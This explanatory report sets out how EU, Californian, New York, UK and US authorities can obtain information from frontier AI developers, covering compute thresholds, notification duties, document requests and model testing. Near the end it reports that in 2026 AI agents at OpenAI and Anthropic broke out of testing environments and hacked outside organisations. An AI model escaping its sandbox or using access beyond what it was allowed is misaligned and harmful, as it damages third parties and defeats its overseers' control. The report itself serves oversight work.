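# What AI regulators can require frontier developers to show them under current law

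## What regulators need to know and how they can find out

Over the past few years the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States have each set up ways for public officials to learn about the most capable AI models and the companies that build them. The usual name for those companies is frontier developers: firms that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. (California law uses the term more narrowly, with a cut-off based on computing power.)

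What officials can find out about an AI model depends on where they work, and often on what the company is willing to show. In the European Union, the European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, under the AI Act of 2024. The Act puts extra duties on developers of "systemic-risk models", whose capabilities or reach could cause harm on a large scale. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to publish some documents and send others to a state office. Neither the British government nor the US federal government has a comparable statute. Both test models by agreement with the companies, and US agencies can also use the investigative powers they have over any business.

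### What the developer holds

Anyone can try a released model and read what its developer has published about it. Most of the rest sits inside the company.

A developer has records of what data it used to train each model and how much computing power the training took. Laws measure that computing power in single arithmetic operations (FLOP), and several use the total to determine whether they cover a model. Nobody outside the company can count it exactly. The developer also has test results. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network unaided or coach a novice through making a pathogen. Safety tests measure how reliably the model refuses such requests and stays within the limits its developer sets. A published score gives an outsider little idea of how hard the testers tried, or of which tests the company ran but didn't report.

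Security records show who can access the model's weights and who has tried to steal them. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Incident logs record when a model or its users caused harm or nearly did. Release plans give the date, the customers and the safeguards, and they are much less useful to an official once the model is out.

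The contents of internal-use records are probably the hardest for an outsider to guess. Before releasing a model, developers use it internally for work such as writing software or running experiments, and they may never release some models. An official may not know that an unreleased model exists, let alone what the company lets it do.

Legislators have considered most of these items. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires each of the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents and manages the risks of internal use. The framework doesn't have to include the logs and test results themselves.

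### Four routes to the information

A filing duty is a legal duty to send information to an authority without waiting for a request. Under California's SB 53, for example, a large frontier developer must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. The advantage of a filing duty is that it works even when officials don't know what to ask about. The drawback is that the legislature decides the contents in advance, and in this case SB 53 requires only a summary.

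A demand power lets an authority choose what to ask a company for and legally obliges the company to answer. Article 91 of the EU AI Act is the clearest example. It allows the European Commission to request the documentation that the Act requires a provider to draw up, and any additional information the Commission needs to assess whether the provider complies. Officials still have to think of what to ask, so a demand power is most useful when they already have a lead, perhaps from a filing or a complaint.

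Documents give the company's account of its model. A legal power to test the model lets the authority check that account by obtaining access to the model and evaluating it. Article 92, again in the European Commission's text, allows the Commission to request access through an API (the interface by which software sends requests to a model) or by other technical means, including access to source code. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that this access can extend to the weights, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. Testing can show that a safeguard fails, but it won't reveal a company's release plans or past break-ins.

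Voluntary access, finally, is access that a developer grants by agreement and may refuse or withdraw. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise block. This deep access also came early, since CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk, two years before the Commission could compel anything similar. The lack of a legal requirement is not enough reason to rank voluntary access last, but it does mean that an official cannot count on having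 access next year, or to a model that a company would prefer not to show.

### The authorities

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Commission issues formal requests and fines, and the AI Office does most of the work behind them. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, dates the Office's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026; before then it could only engage with companies informally. Christoph also describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small for its task, and cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that the Office have at least 160 staff for this supervision by 2030. Without enough staff to read the documents it receives, the Office would gain little from the power to demand them.

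In California the filings go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which otherwise deals with disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers can confidentially submit incident reports and the summaries on internal use. Cal OES reviews the incident reports and may pass them to other parts of government, but it cannot fine anyone. Only the California Attorney General can sue a developer for penalties under SB 53. The Attorney General also receives warnings from employees.

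A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, will administer the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and the new office can make rules. This power makes the office more of a regulator than Cal OES, although the larger penalties again require a lawsuit by the state's attorney general.

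The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US competition and consumer-protection law. It has strong powers to compel documents and testimony, but its mandate covers unfair and deceptive business conduct in general and does not single out frontier AI.

The remaining two bodies test and advise but do not regulate. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that evaluates models by agreement with their developers. CAISI does similar work in the United States, inside the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. Its testing concentrates on national security. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main subjects. Neither body can order a company to hand over a model or punish one for refusing.

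### How to judge a power

Officials can learn much more under one transparency law than under another. The difference depends on what triggers the authority's power to obtain information, what that power covers, how soon the answer comes, whether the authority can follow up, and what happens if the company refuses or misleads.

The laws differ in when developers must disclose information. California requires a developer to publish a report on a model when it deploys the model, so a model kept inside the company doesn't require one. Summaries on internal use are instead due on a regular schedule. The European Commission can request information under Article 91 whenever it needs it to assess compliance, without first having to show that it suspects wrongdoing. The conditions for testing a model are stricter. The AI Office must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and Article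 92 allows testing only if the information the office already has from the company is not enough to assess compliance, or if the office is investigating systemic risks at Union level.

Reach is how much the authority can examine beyond the company's own summary. A regulator that receives a two-page digest of a risk assessment knows that the assessment exists and what the company concluded from it. The full assessment would let the regulator look for weak reasoning, and access to the model would let it rerun the tests.

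The speed of an answer matters more for frontier AI than in many other fields, because a company may train, test and release a model within a few months. In California, a developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. Under the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it will have 72 hours once it has good reason to believe that one has occurred. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the report then goes to an authority suited to the danger, such as the police. The EU sets no standard period for answering a request, so the speed of an answer depends on the deadline the Commission chooses each time.

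The power to ask follow-up questions deserves more weight than it usually gets, because first answers are seldom complete. SB 53 does not empower Cal OES to ask a developer for more detail, or for the full assessment behind a summary. New York goes a little further. Developers there must name a contact person to receive the office's inquiries, and the office may consider further reporting requirements by rule. The Commission can send another request. It can also open what the Act calls a structured dialogue, in which the AI Office asks about a company's internal tests and safeguards before it seeks access to the model. Bank supervisors have more power still, because their examiners have continuing access to a bank's staff and records.

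Under Article 101, in the European Commission's text, a provider that ignores a request, gives an incomplete or misleading answer, or withholds access to a model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, even if it was only negligent. California's maximum is 1 million dollars per violation, and its rule against false statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's maximum is 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for each later one. A developer with a turnover of 10 billion euros would therefore risk a fine of up to 300 million euros for refusing a request from the Commission, but at most 1 million dollars for a missed filing in California. A company of that size would hardly notice the California fine and might worry more about the publicity.

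A company that declines voluntary access breaks no law, but how freely companies can refuse is now an open question in the United States. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework for government access to some frontier models before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order's statement that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in mid-October, when the framework was still unpublished. If Conner is right, refusing could have consequences for a company, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the framework.

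### Why a published safety report is not enough

Frontier developers already publish long reports on their models, but officials need more, mainly because the company decides which tests to run, which results to include and how to describe them. Legislation has only partly changed this. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures; developers have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their assessments, and it lets them redact what they must to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They have to describe what kind of material they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years, but SB 53 gives Cal OES no right to see that version. The reports are still useful, because a materially false statement about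 catastrophic risk is unlawful and a careful reader can find gaps worth asking about. But an honest report can still omit the test that an official most wanted to see. To get that result, the official needs either a right to ask for it or enough access to the model to run the test.

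## Finding out which developers and models are covered

Officials need to know that a model exists and that the law covers it before they can ask about it. They nearly always learn this from the developer, because the laws of the EU, California and New York all start from the computing power used in training. The EU has the clearest procedure, with a duty to notify that can apply before training begins.

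### The EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models have to keep documentation, but they have to notify the European Commission only about models with systemic risk. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions, such as a model that can only transcribe speech.

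A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure these reliably while a model is still in training. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text, therefore presumes that a model has them once the total computation used to train it passes 10^25 FLOP.

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's text, gives the provider at most two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the requirement or it becomes known that it will. Providers usually know beforehand, because they reserve their chips well in advance. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should therefore estimate the total training compute before they start pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. A provider whose estimate is above the threshold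 should notify the Commission immediately, and one whose estimate is below it should keep track of the total throughout development.

The notification can be short, but it has to give the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how the provider arrived at it. The AI Office learns that a large model is coming, which is enough to start asking questions, but it may learn almost nothing about what the model can do.

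### Contesting the label, and designation

A provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. A provider that does this gives the Commission much more information than one that accepts the classification. It must supply evidence, including actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the training techniques.

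The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe, because in its view the risk remains and the provider must keep managing it. The extra duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission agrees with the provider, the duties end when it informs the provider, which must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that its provider has not reported, it can designate the model itself, and the provider risks a fine. It can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) include the size of the model and its training data, its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. Under the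 Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

The Commission can designate on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Designation could make up for the weaknesses of a compute threshold, but only for models the Commission has already heard of. Experts would struggle to run benchmarks on an unreleased model that they can't use.

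### California and New York

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. It covers any developer that has "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, so a company can be covered before it finishes training.

"Large" frontier developers have heavier duties. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. Google DeepMind's total therefore includes Alphabet's revenue. A young company with billions in investment but little revenue would not be large, however much computing power it used. A company that first passed $500 million in 2026 would become large only in 2027.

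The legislature narrowed the bill before passing it. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the final version, *SB 53*, legislators raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute line. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, according to a floor analysis from the California Legislature, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. Only the legislature can act on those recommendations.

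New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such training, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendments of March 2026 aligned it closely with California's law. The compute threshold is 10^26, and the revenue test is identical to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes. The act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. That wording, quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*,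 should cover companies with no office in the state.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the Article 52 notification. Cal OES finds out that a company is covered when the company publishes its safety framework or sends in its first summary, and a company that wrongly believes it is below the threshold does neither. New York's new office should have slightly better information, because the RAISE Act will require frontier developers to file disclosures from January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Those filings will at least show the office which companies consider themselves covered.

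### A worked example

For many language models there is a simple way to estimate training compute, and the Commission's guidelines include it:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is there because, for each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to process the token and another four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well above the EU threshold and about a third of California's.

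The guidelines also let providers estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. One of the Commission's examples uses a chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half speed. With 20,000 of these chips, the model above would take about 42 days to train and would cross 10^25 FLOP on day 12. It matters that the duty starts when the provider can foresee the total, because if the two weeks ran only from the crossing, the Commission might not hear of the model until day 26.

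Now suppose the developer uses another 7 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which it rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. The total rises to 1.06 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model in California. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the threshold counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York modelled its amended act on California's, so it is probably a frontier model there too.

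In the EU, the extra training doesn't change the model's status, but the Commission also counts the compute used for it. *Recital 111*, in the European Commission's text, includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The guidelines add that providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a model is trained on synthetic data that isn't public, the provider must also count the compute used to generate samples it discarded. It can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and training a separate "reward model" to score the main model's answers.

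Such details can decide whether a model near the threshold is covered. If a tenth of the reinforcement learning budget in this example went into training a reward model, the EU method would exclude that compute and give a total of 9.9 × 10^25, just under 10^26. Orrick's summary of the California rule mentions no such exclusion, so a developer there might be unsure which total to use. The EU also accepts an estimate that the provider believes is accurate within 30%. With that margin, a model reported at 1.06 × 10^26 could have used between about 7.4 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26.

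An outsider attempting the same calculation will usually lack both inputs, because many developers keep them secret. The formula also applies only to "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so entering the full parameter count gives too high a figure.

### When the EU rules began to apply

Providers' duties, including notification, have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission expected companies that were by then training or planning a systemic-risk model for release in the EU to notify it within two weeks. It could also classify and designate models from that day. But it could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, so a company that did not notify it faced little immediate risk during the first year.

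Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model, and apply the later deadline to an old model throughout its life. A company that has kept improving a model from early 2025 could therefore argue that the newest version still has until August 2027.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed many of the AI Act's dates in July 2026, but not those for general-purpose models. It postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps the August 2025 start date for duties on general-purpose models and the August 2027 deadline for older models.

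### How a capable model can escape

The most obvious weakness is that developers estimate their own training compute. The Commission expects them to document their assumptions, so an official who doubts an estimate can ask to see them. But if a developer never submits a notification, officials have no estimate to check. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for people who work with providers to report violations, and another channel for companies that build products on general-purpose models. An engineer who knows the size of a training run is probably the person most likely to expose a missing notification.

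Distillation is harder to deal with, because a developer can follow every rule and still end up below the line. The developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and the smaller model can pick up much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Under the guidelines, the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count towards the smaller one's total. For example, training a smaller model with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the 400-billion-parameter model from the example wrote a quarter of those tokens, generating them would add about 4 × 10^24, at two operations per parameter for each token. The total of 7.6 × 10^24 is still below the EU line, and far below California's.

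A company's own small version of a covered model may still be covered, since the Commission could treat it as a further stage of the same model. The gap in coverage is clearer when a different company does the distilling. New York's original act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. The amendment repealed that text, as the bill published by the New York State Senate shows, and replaced it with an article closer to California's law, which according to Mondaq doesn't explicitly cover distilled models.

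The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, that is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could download it, add 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training in a dangerous speciality, and not have to notify the Commission, even though the added training alone exceeds the notification threshold for a new model.

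Foreign developers are covered on paper. The AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the Union market, wherever they are established and whether or not they charge for it, and a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. A company that ignores all this and has no staff or assets in Europe is difficult to pursue. One that offers nothing in Europe generally has no duty to notify at all, even if its model is among the most capable in the world. (How far the laws reach unreleased models is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

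### Whether compute still picks out the most capable models

Legislators chose compute because it is a single number, the developer can estimate it before training starts, and it has tended to rise with capability. A benchmark score is closer to what officials care about, but developers can't get one until there is a model to test. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act describes compute as one of several relevant approximations of capability, and the Commission's guidelines call it "an imperfect proxy".

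The main objection to a fixed compute threshold is that developers keep learning to get more from the same amount of compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. In two years a developer could match the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below the EU line. The definition of a systemic-risk model moves with the most advanced models, but the presumption stays at 10^25 FLOP until somebody changes it, so it also covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. Providers can contest the label for an ordinary model above the line, but no similar procedure requires a company to report an extraordinary model below it.

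The Commission must update the threshold, and add benchmarks, when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but either the European Parliament or the Council can block the change. The figure was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026. Research that could support a revision has begun to appear. According to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, the Commission's Joint Research Centre has published six reports that bear on the regulation of general-purpose models. Raising the threshold would spare the AI Office some paperwork on ordinary models, but it would leave more small, capable models below it. Relying on benchmarks alone also seems wrong to me, because a developer can run them only when much of the training is over.

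### Lists and counts

Article 52 requires the European Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Neither the Commission's page on Article 52 nor its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which explains how to submit a notification, links to such a list. Outsiders therefore have to rely on estimates. The website Tech Jacks Solutions reported that the research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP on 8 May 2026, compared with about 12 in late April. Developers are very unlikely to have released about 18 such models in a couple of weeks, so a change in the counting method is a more likely explanation. Neither figure shows how many models companies have notified to the Commission.

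Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The same article says the law's threshold of 10^26 operations is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. That is hard to reconcile with the dozens of models trained with more than 10^25, which is only one order of magnitude below the threshold. If no company had trained or begun to train a model above the threshold, the law would cover nobody. The estimate is a better guide to which companies the legislature had in mind than to how many the law covers.

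## Obtaining documents in the European Union

Most of what the AI Office wants to know about a systemic-risk model is in the provider's files, but the AI Act requires the provider to disclose little of it unless asked. The provider must notify the Commission of the model, report serious incidents and publish a summary of the training data. For almost everything else, the Office relies on a voluntary code that most of the large Western developers have signed, or it sends a request.

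| Information | How it reaches the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Notice that a systemic-risk model exists | The provider sends it within two weeks |
| Serious incidents | The provider reports them without undue delay |
| Safety framework | Signatories of the code send it within five business days of adopting it |
| Report on a model's risks and safeguards | Signatories of the code send it by the day of release |
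| Technical documentation | The Commission asks for it |
| Test logs, security records, internal correspondence | The Commission asks for them, if it needs them to assess compliance |

### The file a provider keeps ready

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documents and keep them up to date, so that it can provide them to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data and how the provider filtered it, the computing power used in training, and the energy consumed.

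For a systemic-risk model, the provider must add to the file a detailed description of how it evaluated the model, including the criteria, metrics and results. Where applicable, it must also describe its adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and any fine-tuning meant to change the model's behaviour. Providers of open-source models don't have to keep the file unless the model poses systemic risk.

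An official who reads all this will know a good deal about how the company built and tested the model, but Annex XI has no entry for attempted thefts of the weights, plans for the next model or the company's internal use of the current one.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods and document their adversarial testing. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks that may come from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it. They must track and report serious incidents, and they must protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. The article doesn't specify which tests to run or what results are acceptable. Apart from incident reports, it doesn't require the provider to send anything to anyone, so the AI Office might see none of a compliant provider's other work until it asks.

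### The Code of Practice and the Model Report

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fills much of this gap. Independent experts drafted it at the Commission's invitation, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security applies only to those with systemic risk. (The more than 180 organisations that the European Commission counted in August 2026 had signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

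A signatory of the safety chapter first writes a safety framework, which explains how the company will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The framework defines tiers of risk and the safeguards the company would need at each tier. It names the people responsible and the points during development when the company will run lighter checks. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. That estimate may be the most valuable part for an official, because hardly any other document in EU law gives an authority information about models that don't exist yet.

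The company must adopt the framework within four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access. If a company notified the Commission on 1 March and released the model on 1 June, it would have to adopt the framework by 29 March, and the Office would have access by early April, about two months before release.

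The second document, the Model Report, describes one model's abilities and tendencies and how people use it or will use it, including to develop other models. The company has to justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, say what would invalidate that conclusion, and explain how it decided to go ahead. The report covers every systemic risk the company identified. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company attaches any reports by outside evaluators, and if it used no outside evaluators, it has to explain why.

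For each relevant evaluation, the report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples make it harder to write a misleading summary. If a company reports that its model refused to help with a pathogen, an official can read some of the refusals and judge whether the testers tried hard to get its help.

The report is due by the time the company places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version on that day and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim version must contain at least the argument that the risks are acceptable. In the example, the full report could arrive about three weeks after the release, when any harm the official might have spotted could already be happening. A signatory must update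 the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

Signatories send the AI Office their framework and Model Report unredacted, except where a national security law that applies to them requires redactions to the Model Report. This exception matters most for American developers, because a US rule on classified testing could keep results about weapons or cyberattacks from the Commission. Signatories publish only summaries, and only if and as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken the safeguards.

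All of this is still the company's own account. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. The random samples help a little with checking test results, but an official can't check the compute figure from a Model Report alone.

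### Who has signed, and what happens with the others

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, had about two dozen names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and said the rest of the Code was harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list either.

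A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55, and must show by other adequate means that it meets them. The Commission's guidelines suggest analysing the gaps between the company's own measures and those in the Code. They also warn that such companies may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. The warning is reasonable, and it also gives companies a fairly clear incentive to sign.

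The AI Office should expect a safety framework from Meta, which has published one, but the Office has no right to a Model Report on release day. It may see Meta's full risk assessment only after asking for it. A signatory that sends its Model Report late has not necessarily broken the law, since the Code is voluntary, but the Commission would have good reason to ask whether the company is meeting Article 55.

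### A request under Article 91, step by step

Suppose an official has read a Model Report and doubts its claim that the model can't coach a novice through making a pathogen. The report gives an average score and five samples. The official wants the complete results, the instructions to the testers and any internal messages in which staff questioned the test.

The AI Office may first invite the company to a structured dialogue. This is useful when the Office doesn't yet know which documents exist, because a company can explain in an hour how it organises its test records. Staying silent at this stage is not a ground for a fine.

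The next step is to write the request. Article 91, as published by the European Commission, requires it to state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a period for the answer, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. In the example, the purpose might be to assess whether the provider used state-of-the-art methods to evaluate biological risk. A vague purpose would give the company's lawyers grounds to challenge the request later.

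The provider or its EU representative then has to answer. If the provider is a company, the people who can legally represent it answer on its behalf, and they may use lawyers. The company remains fully responsible for mistakes or missing documents, even if an outside lawyer wrote the reply.

A company can ask the European Commission for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. Under the implementing rules, the Commission must then consider whether the delay would harm its investigation. Companies submit replies electronically with a certified signature, and the replies count as received on the day the Commission sends its acknowledgement. The rules also provide for companies to share information in real or near-real time through an API, with the Commission deciding the method and duration. The Commission could therefore use a request to monitor some measure of a model's use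 for weeks, rather than only to obtain a single set of files.

The text is less clear about what happens if a company doesn't reply. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request. But according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a company ignores a first request, the Commission can send a second, and the company risks a fine for not replying only if it ignores that one too. This resembles EU competition law, where a company may ignore a "simple request" but not one that the Commission makes by formal decision. Article 91 doesn't make this distinction, but the Commission headed its first requests "Simple request for information", so it seems to be following the same two-step practice. A developer can therefore probably gain a few weeks by ignoring the first request.

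The Scientific Panel can also prompt a request. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, one expert acts as rapporteur, and at least a third of the members must authorise the request, which means 20 on a panel of 60. The panel must substantiate its request, and the Commission decides whether to send it on to the company.

A third is a lower threshold than the simple majority needed for a qualified alert about systemic risk. The test for the information also differs. It must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's own tasks, which include warning of systemic risks and helping to develop methods for evaluating models. This route might therefore allow questions that have little to do with any one company's compliance.

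### How narrow is "necessary"?

Article 91 most naturally means that the Commission can obtain the documentation that the provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55 without showing any particular need for it. The word "necessary" limits only the additional information that the Commission may request.

Recital 164, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, supports a broad reading. It says the AI Office should be able to take the necessary actions to monitor compliance, and lists document requests among the tools for investigating possible infringements. Recitals don't create powers, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

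Competition law offers better guidance because companies have litigated similar wording there for decades. The EU courts ask whether the Commission could reasonably suppose, when it made the request, that the information would help it determine whether an infringement took place. In 2023 the General Court rejected Meta's challenge to a demand for every internal document that contained certain search terms. Companies have done better when they challenged the Commission's stated reasons. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a large request to the building-materials company HeidelbergCement because the Commission had explained its purpose too vaguely. The courts could treat AI developers differently, but they have no obvious reason to.

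The Commission could easily justify requesting the complete results of the pathogen test, because the average result isn't enough to judge whether the evaluation was state of the art. Requests for internal messages about the test are slightly harder to justify, but the messages could show that the company knew the test was weak. Logs of attempts to steal the weights are relevant to the duty to protect the model. The Commission could probably also justify asking for the next model's release date if it wants to know whether the company will finish its risk assessment in time.

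The list of customers and the prices they pay would be much harder to justify, except where the number of users affects the size of a risk. The same goes for pay, unless the question is whether bonuses reward staff for releasing models early. Nor can the Commission use Article 91 to study the AI industry in general. It needs a provider, and a duty of that provider, to which the question relates. (In competition cases it also can't force a company to admit an infringement, though it can demand the facts and documents that would prove one.)

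The Commission's power to demand documents is weakest for research, because the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development activity on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. A company can argue that records of an exempt test aren't necessary to assess compliance. But Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development, and the Commission can't decide whether the exemption applies without first learning what the model was and what it was doing. It should at least be able to demand those facts. The first real cases have already raised the question of whether it can also demand the whole record of the test.

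### The requests made since August 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations. An OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's agents gained access to three organisations. The Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before it could compel anything (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters).

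The first formal requests followed on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, so the account is first-hand but gives the providers' side. It describes the AI Office as very cooperative before August. In its requests, the Office assumes that providers have since checked whether the rules cover them, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. It also asked providers of systemic-risk models about Article 55.

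Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the questions were about how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of a released model. Virkkunen wouldn't name the recipients. Some providers didn't get the questions because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months.

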